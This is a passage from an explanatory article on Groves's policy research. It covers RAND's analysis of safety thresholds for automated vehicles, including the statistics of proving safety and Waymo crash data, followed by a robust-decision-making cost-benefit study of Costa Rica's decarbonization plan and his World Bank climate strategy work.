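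Kalra and Groves emphasized different points when discussing the findings. In RAND's press release, Kalra called it "sensible" to allow the vehicles once they were moderately safer than a human driver. Kalra also told RAND's writer that the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Groves said in the release that society might tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from people, but that developers could use early deployment to improve the technology faster if the public accepted some mistakes. Groves also called for strong safeguards against hacking, which the model left out, and doubted that lawmakers and industry could settle every other issue, such as liability and privacy, before the vehicles were ready. RAND paid for the work from gifts and its own income. It disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an automated-vehicle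 company, and said this had no influence on the report.

*The Enemy of Good* also suggests that a "middle ground" between the policies might save the most lives overall. In all 500 futures, however, the most permissive policy saved the most lives in the long term. The suggestion makes sense only if the threshold affects public acceptance, an effect the comparison did not include. A full RDM study would have made the middle ground the next plan to test.

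### Proving that a vehicle is 10 percent safer

All three policies require a regulator to know how safe a vehicle is before it goes on sale. In a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and the statistician Susan Paddock had calculated that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety from road data alone. Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

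The basic calculation is short. If vehicles cause deaths at a rate r per mile, the chance that they cover n miles without a death is about e⁻ʳⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no worse than the human average, a developer needs

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3.0 / (1.19 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 250 million miles

without a single death. Demonstrating a 90 percent improvement in the same way takes ten times as far, or about 2.5 billion miles.

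Improve10, the easiest threshold for a vehicle to meet, is the hardest for a regulator to verify from deaths, because a vehicle that is only 10 percent safer than an average driver will still kill nearly as many people. A test needs about 50 billion miles of driving to have an 80 percent chance of passing a vehicle that is 10 percent safer and only a 5 percent chance of passing one that is average.

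Kalra conceded the point in 2017, telling TTNews that "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety." Kalra's 2015 article had proposed performance tests and simulations instead. Specialists still disagree about the mileage calculation. In a December 2025 mailing-list exchange, the safety engineer Philip Koopman called a RAND paper, apparently Kalra and Paddock's, dated. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that neither the questions nor the calculations were dated, and that two pairs of aerospace researchers had reached similar conclusions decades earlier.

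Ladkin is right about the arithmetic for deaths. Injuries are far more common, so a fleet can collect useful evidence about them much sooner, but this helps only after a regulator has let the fleet onto the road.

### Who bears the risk

Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a lower death total, even if measured perfectly, is not enough to make automated vehicles acceptably safe. A company could reduce deaths overall while moving risk onto people who gain nothing from its vehicles. In an invented example, a fleet cuts yearly deaths from 100 to 80, but pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. Koopman and Widen also object to using a fleet's good average record to excuse negligent driving, such as running a red light, when courts do not accept that excuse from human drivers.

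*The Enemy of Good* partly concedes this. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Rand's AV Study* (2017), Kalra and Groves recommend early introduction "from a utilitarian standpoint" but add that society may not accept the remaining crashes. Morrison, an injury researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly pointed out to HealthDay (2017) that Kalra and Groves did not treat statistics as the only consideration.

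Koopman and Widen's objection concerns fairness as well as public tolerance. A fleet that endangers pedestrians would be unfair to them even if the public accepted it. MAVS can count injuries or crashes as well as deaths, so an analyst could run it separately for different groups of road users. This would reveal a transfer of risk, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to allow it. The objection also doesn't show that waiting is better, since delay leaves pedestrians exposed to drunk and distracted drivers.

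### Crash data from driverless taxis

By 2025 some of the study's assumptions could be compared with experience. The largest body of US data comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several cities. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's vehicles had roughly 80 percent fewer crashes involving any reported injury and 85 percent fewer involving a suspected serious injury or worse. By September 2025 the company had reached 127 million miles and put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90 percent.

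Waymo produced these comparisons of its own taxis with human drivers, and the choice of human benchmark affects the results. Waymo also decides where its taxis operate, so the results apply to the streets and conditions it has selected. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, challenged the company's statement that it was "already making roads safer" and the media outlets that repeated it. Still, the reductions in injuries are too large for modest errors in the benchmark to explain.

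There is much less evidence on deaths. At the national average rate, 127 million miles of driving would result in about 1.5 deaths, and a fleet as dangerous as the average would have no deaths over that distance about 22 percent of the time. City streets also have a different death rate from the national road network, which includes fast rural roads. The data are therefore not yet sufficient to determine whether deaths have fallen by 10 percent or by 90 percent, and the choice among the three policies depends on that difference.

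Kalra and Groves modeled vehicles sold to consumers, who would drive them widely and might or might not be able to upgrade them. Waymo sells rides in vehicles it maintains itself, and it can update the whole fleet or withdraw it from a street or a city. Its 127 million miles, driven over several years, equal about one mile in every 26,000 that Americans drive in one year. At that scale, even a 90 percent reduction has almost no effect on national deaths.

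If the reductions in serious injuries carry over to deaths, Waymo reached the Improve75 standard, and perhaps Improve90, with a small fleet and before any mass sale to consumers. This is close to the rapid improvement without widespread deployment that Kalra and Groves called implausible. The match is incomplete because Waymo did much of its learning on public roads while carrying passengers, which a strict ban would have prevented. But a regulator now has an option that the three policies of 2017 did not include. It can license small, closely monitored fleets early and allow general sale only after they have built up a record.

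## National climate plans and the World Bank, 2018 to 2026

By early 2019 Groves was applying RDM to a whole national economy. That year Costa Rica published a National Decarbonization Plan to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, meaning the country would emit no more than its forests absorb. Groves led a RAND project to find out whether the plan would pay for itself. His partners were the University of Costa Rica, the country's environment ministry and the Inter-American Development Bank, which funded the work.

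Groves, Syme and colleagues (2020) describe *The Benefits and Costs of Decarbonizing Costa Rica's Economy* as the first use of RDM to evaluate a national decarbonization strategy. They consulted more than 50 government agencies, industries and other organizations. In workshops in 2019, participants said which results mattered to them and what they were unsure about, and in 2020 they reviewed the early findings and the model's assumptions.

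### How the study counted costs and benefits

The model estimates each sector's emissions by multiplying activity, such as distance driven or number of cattle, by the emissions per unit. A detailed model built at the University of Costa Rica covers transport and electricity, and tracks vehicles, fuels, power plants and their costs. The models for buildings, industry, waste, farming and forests are much simpler, and Groves and colleagues called them coarse. The sectors are linked, so electric cars increase demand for electricity.

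The model runs once with the plan and once without it, and the difference gives the yearly benefits B and costs C. The net benefit is

NB = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + d)ᵗ⁻²⁰¹⁵,

where the sum covers the years 2020 to 2050 and d is the discount rate, which makes money count for less the later it arrives. The central case uses 5 percent, the rate suggested by Costa Rica's central bank.

Avoided climate damage contributes almost nothing to the result, because Groves and colleagues counted only the damage that Costa Rica itself would avoid, which they valued at less than $1 per ton of carbon dioxide. Estimates consistent with the Paris Agreement are often around $50 per ton. The study therefore considers only Costa Rica's national interest. It leaves out any gain in employment and does not work out which households or companies would pay.

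### Where the $41 billion comes from

Costa Rica's net emissions rise from about 12 million tons in 2018 to 19 million in 2050 without the plan and fall to zero with it. The plan's net benefit in the central case is $40.9 billion. The report's summary lists benefits of $78 billion and costs of $37 billion, while a later chapter lists $75 billion and $34 billion, but the net benefit is the same.

| Sector | Main benefits counted | Main costs counted | Cut in 2050 emissions (million tons) | Net benefit ($ billion) |
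|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and forests | Forest services, higher yields | Timber, grazing and crops given up | 6.0 | 21.9 |
| Public and private transport | Cheaper running costs, fewer crashes, less congestion and pollution | Electric vehicles, rail, charging | 4.2 | 17.3 |
| Industry | Higher productivity, energy savings | Cleaner cement and refrigerants | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Freight | Cheaper running costs | Electric and hydrogen trucks, rail | 3.2 | 1.7 |
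| Buildings | Energy savings | Efficiency and electrification | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Waste | Recycled materials, sewage treatment | Collection, sewers, treatment plants | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| Electricity | Counted in the sectors that use the power | New wind and solar capacity | About 0 | −0.7 |

Farming, forests and passenger transport supply about 96 percent of the total. Electricity looks like a loss only because the benefit of cheaper power is counted under its users. Costa Rica already has more hydropower than it needs, so electric vehicles can use existing capacity, and the cost of a kilowatt-hour falls from 14 cents to 5 cents by 2050, compared with 8 cents without the plan.

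### Discounting, forests and traffic

The discount rate matters a great deal because the benefits come late. Before discounting, the plan loses $0.3 billion in 2020, then gains $1.7 billion in 2030, $7.6 billion in 2040 and $12.9 billion in 2050. Interpolating between the published years suggests that more than four-fifths of the discounted total comes after 2035.

The net benefit, discounted to 2020 instead of 2015, is $52.2 billion at a 5 percent rate and $20.0 billion at 10 percent. Doubling the rate removes about 60 percent of the value, but the plan would probably still have a net benefit at a much higher rate because the early losses are so small.

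Forests matter about as much. Groves and colleagues credited the plan with $7.2 billion in benefits from forests that Costa Rica would not clear and $13.5 billion from better forest management. These sums represent services such as clean water, erosion control and support for tourism, few of which have a market price. Another $12.7 billion comes from better health, less congestion and fewer crashes, with crashes making up the largest part. The next table subtracts these items from the central case, using the published figures rather than a new run of the model.

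| Assumption | Net benefit at 5 percent ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Central case | 40.9 |
| Forest services worth half as much | 30.6 |
| No value for health, crashes or congestion | 28.2 |
| No value for forest services | 20.2 |
| No value for any of these | 7.5 |

The plan still breaks even in the last row, mainly because electric vehicles cost less to run and maintain. This result is a stronger argument for the plan than the $41 billion, because a skeptic can accept it without agreeing on the price of a forest. The $13.5 billion for better forest management is probably the weakest large item, because it depends on the forests reliably improving and on a reliable price for that improvement.

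### The futures in which the plan fails

Groves and colleagues then varied about 350 factors, including the price of electric vehicles, the growth of public transport, the carbon that forests absorb and the value of each benefit. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each factor into equal slices and draws one value from every slice, so that a modest number of runs covers the full range. They combined 1,000 such draws, plus the central assumptions, with economic growth of 2, 3.5 and 4 percent a year:

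3 × (1,000 + 1) = 3,003 futures.

The costs of Costa Rica's decarbonization plan exceeded its benefits in fewer than 1 percent of the futures studied. The abstract of *The Benefits and Costs Of Decarbonizing Costa Rica's Economy* (2020) on the development bank's website gives the number of such futures as 22, but the report itself and RAND's *Costa Rica Leads the Way in Cutting Carbon Emissions* (2021) both give 21.

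All of these failures came from two transport problems occurring together. In the first, electric buses, trucks and trains stayed expensive while the country bought many electric trucks. In the second, taxis carried few passengers and electric bus lines developed slowly, so vehicles covered more miles and caused more crashes and congestion. When only one of these problems occurred, the plan's benefits still covered its costs.

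Because so few futures failed, Groves and colleagues also applied scenario discovery to the quarter of futures in which transport brought the smallest gains, less than $15.5 billion. Two sets of conditions covered 68 percent of these futures. In the first, the economy grew by only 2 percent a year, and electric and hybrid vehicles cost more than 91 percent as much as conventional ones in 2050. In the second, these vehicles cost at least 23 percent more than conventional ones, freight demand was high, and few people switched to public transport or shared cars. In the model, electric and hybrid vehicles cost about 80 percent more than conventional ones in 2018.

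Slow growth reduces the plan's benefits because there is less traffic, and so less fuel to save and fewer crashes to prevent. Fast growth makes the emissions goal harder to meet. Groves and colleagues counted that goal as missed if emissions in 2050 were more than a tenth of their 2018 level. The plan missed the goal in 41 percent of futures with 4 percent growth, 13 percent of those with 3.5 percent growth and almost none with 2 percent. Overall, it met the goal and produced a net benefit in 81 percent of futures.

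As in any RDM study, these results depend on the ranges of values tested. At least 70 percent of private vehicles were electric by 2050 in all 3,003 futures, so none covers a case where Costa Rica adopts the plan but largely fails to electrify its cars. Such a failure would probably hurt the emissions goal more than the net benefit, because drivers who keep their gasoline cars also avoid the cost of new ones. Similarly, the assumed value of a hectare of wet primary forest never fell below $15,000 a year.

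Groves and colleagues compared one version of the plan with no plan. Their results are good evidence that the plan as a whole is better than doing nothing, but not that it is the best plan. They suggested changes, such as faster government spending on public transport if electric cars stay expensive, but did not test a revised plan.

### How Costa Rica used the study

The study's sponsors and partners had a stake in the plan. The Inter-American Development Bank was investing in it, and co-author Andrea Meza Murillo was environment minister by the time the report appeared. In a foreword, Meza and President Carlos Alvarado wrote that the plan "will bring USD 41 billion in net benefits," without the uncertainty the rest of the report emphasizes.

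According to RAND, the findings supported government decisions on roughly $500 million in loans for an electric train in San José. Groves and DeLeon later reported in *Developing and Implementing a Net Zero Development Pathway in a Middle-Income Country* that the wider plan attracted at least $2.4 billion in low-cost international finance from 13 sources. They also credited the president's personal backing and the government's own technical staff, so the study deserves only part of the credit.

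The pandemic reached Costa Rica while the study was under way. Unemployment peaked at more than 24 percent in 2020, and women and low-paid workers lost a disproportionate share of jobs. In *A Green Costa Rican COVID-19 Recovery*, Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2022) used a model of the whole economy to examine whether the plan's investments could help in the short term. In their simulation, five years of investment offset the pandemic's lingering effects on jobs and output, a benefit the 2020 study had left out. They recommended extra help with hiring and training for women and less skilled workers.

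### The move to the World Bank

Groves worked on the Costa Rica report of November 2020 as a RAND researcher. On August 30, 2021, RAND wrote that he was "now with" the Climate Change Group of the World Bank, which lends to and advises governments in developing countries. He probably moved between those dates.

Groves works in the World Bank Group's Climate Finance and Economics Unit, according to the bank's undated profile of him. He co-leads a program that helps governments write long-term low-emission strategies. These usually run to mid-century, longer than the national targets that governments submit under the Paris Agreement. Costa Rica submitted its decarbonization plan to the United Nations as its long-term strategy in 2019.

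In a blog post on this work, the World Bank describes helping governments compare the risks of failing to decarbonize, such as losing export markets, with possible gains in jobs, cleaner air and lower energy bills. Drawing on Costa Rica's experience, Groves and DeLeon advised governments of other middle-income countries to keep control of the analysis, so that their own officials can defend it, and to set up independent checks on progress. They warned that public loans would not be enough without private money, and that local authorities often lack the skills to design projects.

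His most recent publication on the subject, *From Paper to Practice* (Sutherland, Groves and Ugliano, 2026), is a guide for governments. It draws on interviews and surveys of people who write and carry out such strategies, and on the experience of officials, Bank staff and consultants in the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Türkiye and Uzbekistan.

### Country Climate and Development Reports

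Groves also works on the Bank's Country Climate and Development Reports (CCDRs), although his profile does not list any that he led or co-wrote. The Bank announced the series in 2021 to examine how a country can pursue its development goals while cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, according to its *What You Need to Know About Country Climate and Development Reports* (2022). It published the first report, on Türkiye, in June 2022. The series covered 60 economies by October 2024 and 100 by October 2026, according to the Bank's *What 100 Economies Have Taught Us About Climate and Development*.

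For each report, Bank staff combine studies of sectors such as energy, water and farming with models of the whole economy, then recommend the reforms and investments they consider most important. In the Philippines, the Bank found that less damage from air pollution could by itself justify the cost of changing the energy system, an argument much like the one for Costa Rica.

A CCDR presents the Bank's view and does not bind the government, but the Bank uses its recommendations to plan lending and the International Monetary Fund uses them to design climate loans. According to the World Bank's own review, *From Knowledge to Action* (2024), Cambodia adopted several recommendations, including a higher target for renewable energy, and the Dominican Republic, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan used their CCDRs to prepare long-term strategies. Bank staff acknowledge that they cannot trace a policy to a single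 report.

Outside groups have asked for more from the CCDRs. The Bank Information Center's *What are some missed opportunities*, a review of early CCDRs, calls for development paths that fit the Paris Agreement and more advice on overcoming institutional barriers. E3G's *Integration of climate change into country level work* credits some reports with urging governments to strengthen their targets, but recommends involving all the relevant groups in each country. The World Bank says it worked more closely with governments and local organizations on later reports.

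Carrying out the recommendations also requires finance, and the Bank has become less committed to providing it. In June 2026 the Bank's board dropped a goal of devoting 45 percent of the Bank's investments to climate work, according to the World Resources Institute's *World Bank Extends Climate Change Action Plan* (2026). The board extended the rest of the climate plan, under which the Bank had begun the CCDRs, and agreed to review it.
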